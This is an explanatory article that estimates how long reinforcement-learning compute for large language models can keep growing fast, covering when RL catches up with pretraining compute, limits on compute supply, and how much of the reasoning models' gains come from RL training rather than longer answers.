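# How long reinforcement learning scaling can sustain fast AI progress: the forecasts and their record

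## What does it mean to forecast how long RL scaling can last?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by having it attempt tasks and adjusting it towards the attempts that score well. Since late 2024, the developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, have used RL at growing scale as a second stage of training, and much of the models' progress in mathematics, programming and science has come from that stage. RL scaling means using more computation for it. At first, developers could increase that computation tenfold every few months because they had started from very little. But once RL uses as much computation as the rest of training, it can grow only about as fast as total training computation. Forecasters of RL scaling try to predict when that will happen and how it will affect the pace of AI progress.

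### The two stages of training

Pretraining comes first. The developer takes a very large body of text and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate": the model receives the first three words, and what counts is the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token in a test text, and average the results. The average is the pretraining loss, which also goes by the name log-perplexity. A model that gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 gets 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.9 gets 0.11, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this simple process is where the intelligence of modern AI comes from, and that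 most other methods only harness it. (Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

Pretraining produces the base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably apply it to hard problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the RL stage that follows as teaching the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. Developers also use other methods after pretraining, notably supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, so the boundaries of "the RL stage" are a bit blurry in practice.

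Pretraining loss does not measure what the RL stage adds, and capability can evidently rise a good deal while the loss barely changes. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. Anthropic obtained these scores under differing test settings, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution.

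### What happens in an RL step

An RL step starts with a task, such as a competition problem with a known answer. The model makes several complete attempts at it, called rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made 16 per question, according to Brown's lecture *RL for LLMs*. A program scores each rollout, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then updates the model's internal numbers to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

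GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, sets how strongly an update favours or discourages each attempt by comparing its score with those of the others in its group. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. Dividing by the group's standard deviation (0.43) gives weights of about +1.7 for the right attempts and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. RL therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and it needs harder ones as the model improves. An environment is a task or family of tasks together with its tools and scoring, and building environments has become a large part of the work.

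Mathematics and code came first because a program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against tests, millions of times at little cost. No comparable check exists for a short story. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared early reasoning models with ordinary models and found large gains on a competition mathematics test, but barely any on benchmarks for creative writing and for identifying where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks it could check showed essentially no gain. There are exceptions, such as reasoning models' lead on a test of open-ended creative answers, so ease of checking probably explains much of where the early gains fell, but not all of it.

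RL also changed how models answer. Brown shows that accuracy and response length rose together during R1-Zero's training. This is probably because rollouts that work through intermediate steps, or go back and catch a mistake, reach the right answer more often, so the updates favour them and the model learns to work at length. A model that works through a problem at length before answering is called a reasoning model. According to Brown, OpenAI's o1, from 2024, works for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. The extra tokens use more inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses to answer. A reasoning model's better score therefore reflects both more training and more compute per answer, which makes it hard to attribute the gain to RL compute alone.

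### Counting compute, and what a tenfold increase buys

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. They can often estimate it from the hardware. Nvidia, for example, reported 140,000 chip-hours for the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model. Each chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed that training achieved 30% of that speed, which gives roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The largest training runs in early 2025 exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

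Charts of compute normally use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. Returns are log-linear when each such step adds the same amount to a score. For example, a model might score 40 points with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of RL, 50 with 10<sup>24</sup> and 60 with 10<sup>25</sup>. These results form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which looks like steady progress, but the second ten points took ten times as much additional compute as the first.

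Now add time. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, almost certainly meaning RL compute. At that rate RL compute passes through three orders of magnitude a year, and the imaginary model gains 30 points a year. If RL compute grows only fourfold a year, that is 0.6 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 4), and the model gains 6. In general:

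points gained per year = points per tenfold increase × log<sub>10</sub>(yearly growth factor)

Each tenfold increase in compute still produces the same gain, but yearly progress has dropped by four-fifths because those increases now take longer. Most worries about RL scaling rest on some version of this calculation.

Real returns may be less regular. In 2025, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 looked roughly log-linear, at least on mathematics, but it knew of no rigorous research on this. A percentage score also can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100. Forecasters tracking progress over several years need scales with no upper limit, and two have become standard.

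The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's overview into one number, and success on harder benchmarks raises a model's score more. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In a trend that Epoch AI fitted to data from September 2026, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning training.

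The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current estimates, mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The hours measure the human labour a task requires, and models usually finish faster. METR (2026) set out to correct this point because people often misread the figure as the time a model can work on its own. When the ECI came out, five points on it corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

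### The runway and the catch-up point

The runway is how much longer RL can keep producing gains at the recent pace, measured in time and in further growth in RL compute. The catch-up point is when a model's RL compute equals its pretraining compute.

Simple arithmetic gives the point at which RL compute catches up with pretraining compute. Suppose RL uses a hundredth of the compute of pretraining, RL compute grows tenfold every four months, and pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. RL compute then grows by 3 orders of magnitude a year and pretraining compute by 0.6, so the gap of 2 orders of magnitude closes in about ten months. If RL started at a thousandth instead, catching up would take about fifteen months. A tenfold error in the starting level, which is quite possible given how little developers publish, therefore moves the date by only five months. This is why Epoch AI could say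 in May 2025, with very rough inputs, that RL might reach the scale of the largest training runs within a year or so.

At the catch-up point, RL accounts for half of the compute used in the two stages. A developer who then moved all of that compute to RL could double RL compute once, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude, but would have none left to train a new base model. After that, RL compute can grow only if total compute grows.

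But the runway can end before the catch-up point if developers run out of useful tasks while compute is still plentiful. It can also continue past that point if better training methods make up for the slower growth in compute.

### Three claims that people run together

People discussing RL scaling often conflate three claims: that RL compute will grow more slowly, that each tenfold increase in it will produce smaller gains, and that overall AI progress will slow.

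Given the arithmetic, growth in RL compute is almost certain to slow, and the dispute is about when. Slower growth doesn't imply that each tenfold increase in compute will yield a smaller gain. The imaginary model gained ten points per tenfold increase both before and after its compute growth slowed. Returns would fall for some other reason, such as the tasks becoming too easy to teach the model anything, or RL having already drawn out most of what the base model can offer. That could happen early, while compute is still growing tenfold every few months.

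If returns to RL fall, whether AI progress as a whole slows depends on how much of the recent progress came from RL compute and on whether anything else speeds up. Neither is settled. Epoch AI allowed that most of the progress in reasoning models might have come from better data and algorithms rather than from compute. Pretraining also seems to have picked up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found from figures OpenAI released that the loss of its base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the same figures to mean that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining, and that pretraining began to contribute again with GPT-5.3.

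Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI scaling, suspects that curve reflects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text. Radar Digital adds that measures of capability have not accelerated to match. So the figure of seven may well be off, and a jump in one input evidently need not produce a matching jump in overall capability. But if the improvement in pretraining is even partly real, models could keep getting better for a while after the gains from RL level off.

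"Progress as a whole" also depends on the measure used. Of four measures that Epoch AI examined, three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, from a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no change of pace. Developers may not have aimed their RL at that kind of setting, but with only about a year of earlier data, a real change could also have gone undetected. If RL sped up progress on some measures more than others, the slowdown when RL scaling runs out would presumably be uneven too.

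### What a forecaster has to estimate

To get from compute to progress, a forecaster needs a value, or at least a guess, for each of these:

- The starting level of RL compute. Developers rarely publish it, and it is not obvious what to include. Failed experiments can cost far more than the final run, and some models get much of their reasoning ability from supervised fine-tuning on another model's work.
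- The growth rate of RL compute. The tenfold jump from o1 to o3 in four months is the usual basis, and it is one data point.
- The growth of total training compute, which limits RL after the catch-up point. Epoch AI put it at about fourfold a year in 2025.
- The returns per tenfold increase, on a stated yardstick, and whether they stay constant as compute grows.
- Efficiency gains. Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, and forecasters allow for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency, which gives effective compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and training also becomes three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the imaginary model gains nearly 11 points a year instead of 6. This term is probably not small: most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, Radar Digital reports, which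 is below the largest runs of early 2025.
- The supply of tasks that are varied, hard enough to teach the model something, and possible to score.
- Transfer, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. A forecast about competition mathematics can do almost without it. A forecast about AI progress in general leans on it heavily, because so much of the work people do has no answer that a program can check.

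## When does RL compute catch up with pretraining, and how fast can it grow afterwards?

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in May 2025 that RL might reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. His estimate has few enough inputs to check by hand, and one of them matters much more than the rest.

### Where the inputs come from

The growth rate comes from a single chart. When OpenAI announced o3, it plotted the scores of o1 and o3 on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against compute, and the finished o3 had ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters didn't say what kind of compute the axis measured. You argued that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had ten thousand times less compute than o3 and already scored about 25%. If the axis showed total compute, a model with so little could hardly have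 solved competition problems, and OpenAI would have had to train a series of models with pretraining barely begun, which would be a strange experiment. This argument seems right, but the chart gives only the ratio between the two models' compute, not a FLOP figure for either.

To estimate the absolute level, You turned to models whose developers had published more. Ege Erdil had estimated in an earlier issue of the same newsletter that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL, which took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost about $1 million. That is a fifth of what DeepSeek spent on pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3. R1 scored about as well as o1, so You used it as a rough stand-in. o1 is probably larger, since it costs more to run, and a larger model needs more FLOP per token. But nobody outside the two companies knows which of them trained more efficiently.

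The other two models are less helpful. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of RL, under 1% of the 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> used to pretrain its base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took far less. Microsoft ran 90 RL steps with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts. At roughly 10,000 tokens each (You's reading of a graph), they total 460 million tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the 14-billion-parameter model needed about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. That is about 1/15,000 of R1's RL compute, though Phi-4-reasoning also had impressive scores.

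Microsoft could use such a small RL stage because it had first fine-tuned the model on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia did the same with reasoning generated by R1. We therefore can't learn much from either figure about what it takes to advance the frontier, and a good benchmark score is not evidence of a large RL run.

You's last hint came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, at a cost of about $6 million. At that rate, $1 million buys 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, close to the estimate for R1, and hundreds of millions buy 10<sup>26</sup> or more. The match with R1 is mildly reassuring, but Amodei may have been giving a hypothetical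 or guessing at other companies' costs, and he wrote after R1 had come out.

### Working out the date

You put the largest training runs of the time at just over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, growing about fourfold a year. If the leading RL runs were near R1's 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, they had 2.2 orders of magnitude to go. The target also moves away at 0.05 orders of magnitude a month, so:

months to catch up = gap ÷ (monthly growth of RL compute − monthly growth of the frontier)

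with everything in orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase every four months is 0.25 a month, which gives 2.2 ÷ 0.20, or about 11 months. At one tenfold increase every three months the answer is 8 months, and at one every five months it is 15. Counting from January 2025, when R1 was already out, RL would have drawn level between September 2025 and April 2026.

The table varies the starting level and the pace. The entries are months until RL reaches the frontier.

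| RL compute at the start (FLOP) | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> (Llama-Nemotron Ultra) | 10 | 14 | 19 | 38 | 85 |
| 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> (DeepSeek-R1) | 8 | 11 | 15 | 30 | 67 |
| 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> (ten times R1) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 37 |

The catch-up date depends most on how fast RL compute grows, which is also the input with the least evidence. Slowing that growth from tenfold every four months to tenfold every eight delays the date by a year and a half. At tenfold every twenty months, RL never catches up, because frontier compute grows just as fast. The other inputs matter much less. Putting frontier compute at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> instead of 10<sup>26</sup> adds three and a half months, and whether it grows threefold or fivefold a year changes the date by one month.

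The catch-up point compares a model's RL compute with its own pretraining compute, whereas You's comparison was with the largest training runs anywhere. R1's RL compute was already a fifth of its pretraining compute, so a fivefold increase, less than three months of growth at the o3 pace, would have closed the gap. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have taken an increase of more than 160-fold. A developer with a modest base model can thus pass its catch-up point long before its RL runs are among the largest in the world. After that, each further increase costs a lot relative to what the developer has already spent on the model, but the chips for it may still exist. A developer whose base model is at the frontier faces the high cost and the shortage of chips at the same time.

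### Why the increases become expensive

Early on, RL could grow tenfold almost for free. Let *r* be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. If pretraining stays the same size, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the compute for the whole model by

(1 + 10*r*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

We can also ask how long a developer would take to cover the increase if its compute for a training run grew fourfold a year.

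| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total compute multiplies by | Months of growth at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 20% (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5 | 8 |
| 100% (catch-up point) | 5.5 | 15 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 | 19 |

Once RL uses nearly all training compute, it can grow tenfold only if total compute does too, which takes 20 months at fourfold a year, a fifth of the o3 pace.

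The table also shows that growth in the compute budget can support a tenfold increase in RL compute every four months only until RL reaches about 7% of pretraining compute. After that, a developer who wants to keep the pace has to take compute from something else, such as pretraining, experiments or serving customers. A sharp slowdown at the catch-up point is therefore a simplification, and a gradual one starting earlier is more likely.

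At DeepSeek-V3's rate, an RL stage the size of R1's costs about $1.2 million. The same tenfold increases would raise that to $12 million, $120 million, $1.2 billion and $12 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* put OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute in 2025 at about $9 billion. A leading company could therefore afford three increases, but the fourth would have cost more than OpenAI's entire projected R&D compute spending for the year. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which reduces these costs only modestly.

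These dollar figures are probably too low, because an RL FLOP costs more than a pretraining FLOP. The model spends much of RL generating rollouts, which uses a smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than ordinary training does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of peak speed. For RL, it gives 5% to 20% in the main text but only 1% to 10% in the appendix. At the geometric mean of each range, an RL FLOP costs 2.3 times as much as a pretraining FLOP using the main text's figures, and about 7 times as much using the appendix's.

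A developer that uses equal chip time for both stages would then put only 14% to 44% as many FLOP into RL as into pretraining. At the May 2025 growth rates, RL catches up in chip time two to four months before it catches up in FLOP. That gap is small, but it makes company announcements hard to interpret, because companies usually don't say which unit they mean.

### What developers have disclosed

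xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first to announce that it had caught up. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI described running RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times more compute than before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the comparison as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. That was six months after R1, a little ahead of even the fast end of the estimate that starts from R1's level.

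xAI published no FLOP count for the RL stage, and its statement allows more than one reading. If "scale" meant GPUs or chip time, RL may still have been well short of pretraining in FLOP. xAI also credited new infrastructure and algorithms with making training six times more compute-efficient. The tenfold increase most naturally means physical compute, but if it included the efficiency gain, physical compute rose less than twofold.

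At the launch event, according to R&D World, Musk said that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4, a hundredfold increase overall. If Grok 4 kept Grok 3's amount of pretraining and RL grew tenfold to match it, then Grok 3's RL was a tenth of its pretraining, and total compute grew by a factor of only 1.8 between the two models. For total compute to grow tenfold, RL would have had to far exceed pretraining. So either Musk was not talking about total compute or one of the statements is imprecise.

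Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said at the same event that Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Ba can't have known this precisely, since rival labs don't publish their RL compute. If he was about right, a rival whose RL compute grew at the o3 pace would have matched Grok 4's around November 2025.

The evidence for OpenAI is indirect. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large pretrained model, and GPT-5, released that summer, used less total training compute. Epoch AI, which counts only the final training run and not experiments, attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to focus on scaling post-training. GPT-5's RL therefore used less compute than GPT-4.5's entire training run, but it may still have used more than GPT-5's own pretraining, since a smaller base model takes less compute to pretrain. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than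 GPT-4.5 once the company had worked out how to scale post-training productively. If Epoch AI's account is right, know-how limited the size of RL runs in 2025 at least as much as chips did.

The clearest case of RL compute overtaking pretraining compute is Composer 1.5, a coding model released in February 2026 by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement. Digital Applied reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Post-training includes more than RL, so the compute for RL alone could be a bit lower.

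If Composer 1.5's post-training compute only just passed its pretraining compute, then in the previous version it was about a twentieth of pretraining compute. The twentyfold increase would then have roughly doubled the model's total compute. Another twentyfold increase would multiply the total by more than ten.

Cursor then switched its base to Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described continued pretraining and RL on that base, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Cursor says 85% of the model's compute went to "additional training and RL", nearly six times what went into the original base. Some unknown part of the 85% is continued pretraining, so six is only an upper limit on the ratio of RL compute to original pretraining compute.

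Another tenfold increase in that 85% would multiply the model's total compute by 8.7. Cursor's next model is about as big a step. It is significantly larger and trained from scratch with ten times more total compute on Colossus 2, in partnership with SpaceXAI, which now runs xAI's clusters. Cursor could make such a jump well past its catch-up point because it had been using far less compute than the largest clusters offer. A company already training at the limit of its hardware has no partner that could provide a similar increase.

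In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, which is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the 2025 picture. According to Kaplan, these models include some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many models used "considerably less", and reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL. So pretraining and RL together took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for each of these models. If the two were equal, each was below 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

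If frontier compute was 10<sup>26</sup> in early 2025 and followed the trend of fourfold growth a year, it would have reached about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> by the middle of 2026. Most Claude models used at most an eighth of that. Their total compute evidently didn't follow the trend that RL compute was supposed to join, and their RL compute can't have followed it either.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov also notes that the kind of FLOP is uncertain. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so one run can take twice as much chip time as another with the same FLOP count. Anthropic has not published how the total divides between pretraining and RL, so the catch-up point for Claude is unknown.

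A shortage of chips can't be the whole reason for runs this small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. Together, these could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four days at 30% of peak speed, or about twelve days at the 10% that might be typical for RL. Anthropic could have trained those models with much more compute if it had been willing to take chips away from other work.

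### What else the chips are doing

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final training runs, including pretraining and post-training, with their total spending on research and development compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest of the three companies' spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

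These estimates have wide error bars. Denain and Wu had to estimate the training compute of MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run total. Without the Hailuo models, the final-run share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12%. They also measured spending rather than FLOP, and final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, the share was below a quarter at all three companies, which differ greatly in size, and that finding is likely to remain true.

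A company that raised the final run's share of its compute from 10% to 30% could triple the size of that run without buying more chips, which equals about nine and a half months of growth at fourfold a year. But it could do this only once, and it would be giving up experiments it needs to learn how to use a large run well. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL scaling at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to the big spend.

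RL may need even more of this exploration than pretraining, because developers have to find out which tasks and scoring methods work. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that persistent research costs could keep reasoning models from scaling as far as the cost of the final run alone implies. If final runs account for a tenth of research spending, an RL stage costing $1.2 billion implies a research budget of at least $12 billion.

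Serving customers uses the same chips as training. Transformer cites one estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's compute. It also reports You's explanation of why GPT-5 was not a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP pretraining run, the size implied by the trend of earlier GPT models. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and such a run would have occupied roughly half of them for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" given the company's other needs.

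That particular obstacle has shrunk. With the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025, half the fleet could do the run in about six and a half weeks. (You nevertheless expected no new pretraining run of that size before 2027.)

But demand has grown too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% that year. A newsletter article listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Developers therefore give up potential revenue when they use chips for RL. This slows RL growth but does not necessarily stop it, because revenue also pays for new data centres.

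### How fast total compute can grow

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from May 2026, is still that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year, though Epoch warned that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months. Judging by GPT-5 and the Claude models of 2026, the training compute of released models may well have grown more slowly since early 2025, so the estimate is better read as a trend developers could follow than as a record of what they did.

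Hardware figures are firmer. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from this that OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold a year, faster than its power capacity because chips also became more efficient. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12, power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Third-party forecasts for 2026 point to another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power.

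The limit on growth is slightly lower for a run that has to fit in one data centre. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which works out at 3.3 times a year, or tenfold in 23 months. This probably constrains pretraining more than RL, because chips in different places can generate rollouts separately and send back the results.

The world's total stock of AI compute grew roughly threefold in 2025, more slowly than OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic could outpace it because they started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that the two had 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) probably had less than half. The rest goes to uses such as recommendation systems, image generation and smaller developers'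 models.

Developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute for long. Suppose that two companies together hold 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years, and passes 80% within five years. If several other developers are growing this fast, they all reach the limit sooner. Their growth then has to fall to the world's rate, so a tenfold increase takes 25 months instead of 20.

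The world's AI compute may not keep growing at its current rate either. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of gross world product. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year, which seems feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

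If spending stayed flat, the stock of compute would still grow, because companies would keep adding chips and each year's chips would be better than the last. But growth would slow quickly. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, spending then stays constant, chips become 30% more cost-effective annually, and no old chips are retired. The stock grows by a factor of 1.9 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Under these assumptions, the next tenfold increase takes more than five years, compared with the four months between o1 and o3.

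## How much of the gain comes from RL training and how much from longer thinking?

A reasoning model's higher score comes partly from RL training and partly from longer answers. Developers pay for training once, however many people use the model, but they pay for longer answers on every question. If most of the gain comes from longer answers, improving models through RL will keep raising the cost of using them, and having more customers won't spread that cost.

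Toby Ord argued in two October 2025 essays that most of the gain comes from longer answers and that RL compute itself adds surprisingly little. He based both claims on his reading of a few public charts.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet at equal length

Separating the two contributions requires scores and answer lengths for both a reasoning model and the model it started as, and outsiders rarely have all of this data. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* uses data that Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had gathered on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Like them, Ord assumed that its base model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6, although that version was already a finished assistant and so only loosely a "base model".

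Ho and Berg split the gain by testing 3.7 with thinking switched off. They credited RL with the improvement from 3.6 to 3.7 without thinking, and longer reasoning with the rest. Each accounted for about half of the gain. But they pointed out that even with thinking off, 3.7's answers were about twice as long as 3.6's. Some of the gain they credited to RL therefore came from longer answers.

Ord separated the two gains by plotting 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic axis. The points lie close to a straight line, which shows the score 3.7 would get if its answers were as short as 3.6's. The difference between that score and 3.6's actual score is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the increase, up to 3.7's best score, is the gain from longer reasoning.

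| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the best score required answers about 30 times as long as 3.6's, at about 30 times the cost per question. On GPQA Diamond, the best score required more than ten times as much compute.

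This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, at an early stage of RL scaling. The straight line also can't be right near 0% or 100%, though Ord reports that the share from RL stays smaller than the share from longer thinking with any S-shaped curve. If Anthropic improved the pretrained model between 3.6 and 3.7, the true RL share is even smaller.

I'd put more weight on a different problem, which is that the percentages depend on the order of counting.

 

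Nobody has published the score that 3.6 would get with answers 30 times as long. Suppose it would gain nothing from the extra length because it had never learned to use it. Counting length first and RL second would then attribute none of the 34-point gain on MATH to longer answers and all of it to RL. Ord counts RL first, and attributes 6 points to RL and 28 to longer answers. Both orders are valid because RL and longer answers work together. Under either one, a customer who won't pay for long answers gets about 6 of the 34 points.

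### The slopes on the o1 and o3 charts

The Claude comparison covers the first, small amount of RL. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses two charts from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, to find out what ten or a hundred times more would do. Both charts plot o1's accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. One varies the compute used for RL training, and the other varies the compute o1 uses to think about each problem. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord could tell that each covers a factor of about 100.

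Over that range, more inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and more RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. These gains are hard to compare as percentages, which bunch together near 0 and 100. The logarithm of the odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) has no upper or lower limit, so both gains can be measured on the same scale.

| What grows 100-fold | Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds | Log-odds gained per tenfold increase |
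|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | 20% to 80% | 0.25 to 4 | −1.39 to 1.39 | 1.39 |
| RL compute | 33% to 66% | 0.49 to 1.94 | −0.71 to 0.66 | 0.69 |

Ten times more inference compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by four, while ten times more RL compute only doubles them, so the RL slope is half the inference slope. Going from 20% to 80% accuracy multiplies the odds by 16, which takes two tenfold increases in inference compute or four in RL compute. The four tenfold increases multiply to Ord's figure of 10,000. A tenfold increase in RL compute improves the odds about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute (the square root of 10 is 3.2).

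Ord checked the slope on the chart from the o3 launch, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. The odds of a correct answer rise from 0.35 to 7.3, a factor of 21, which means they multiply by about 2.1 with each tenfold increase in compute. This slope is slightly better than the one on the o1 chart. At this rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,500 times more RL compute, compared with 10,000 times at the o1 rate. The check is only partly independent because three of the four orders of magnitude are o1's training again, measured on another version of AIME.

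The 10,000 figure is also very sensitive to how one reads the chart. An error of three percentage points at each end could lower it to about 2,300, if RL took o1 from 30% to 69%, or raise it to about 100,000, if RL took o1 from 36% to 63%.

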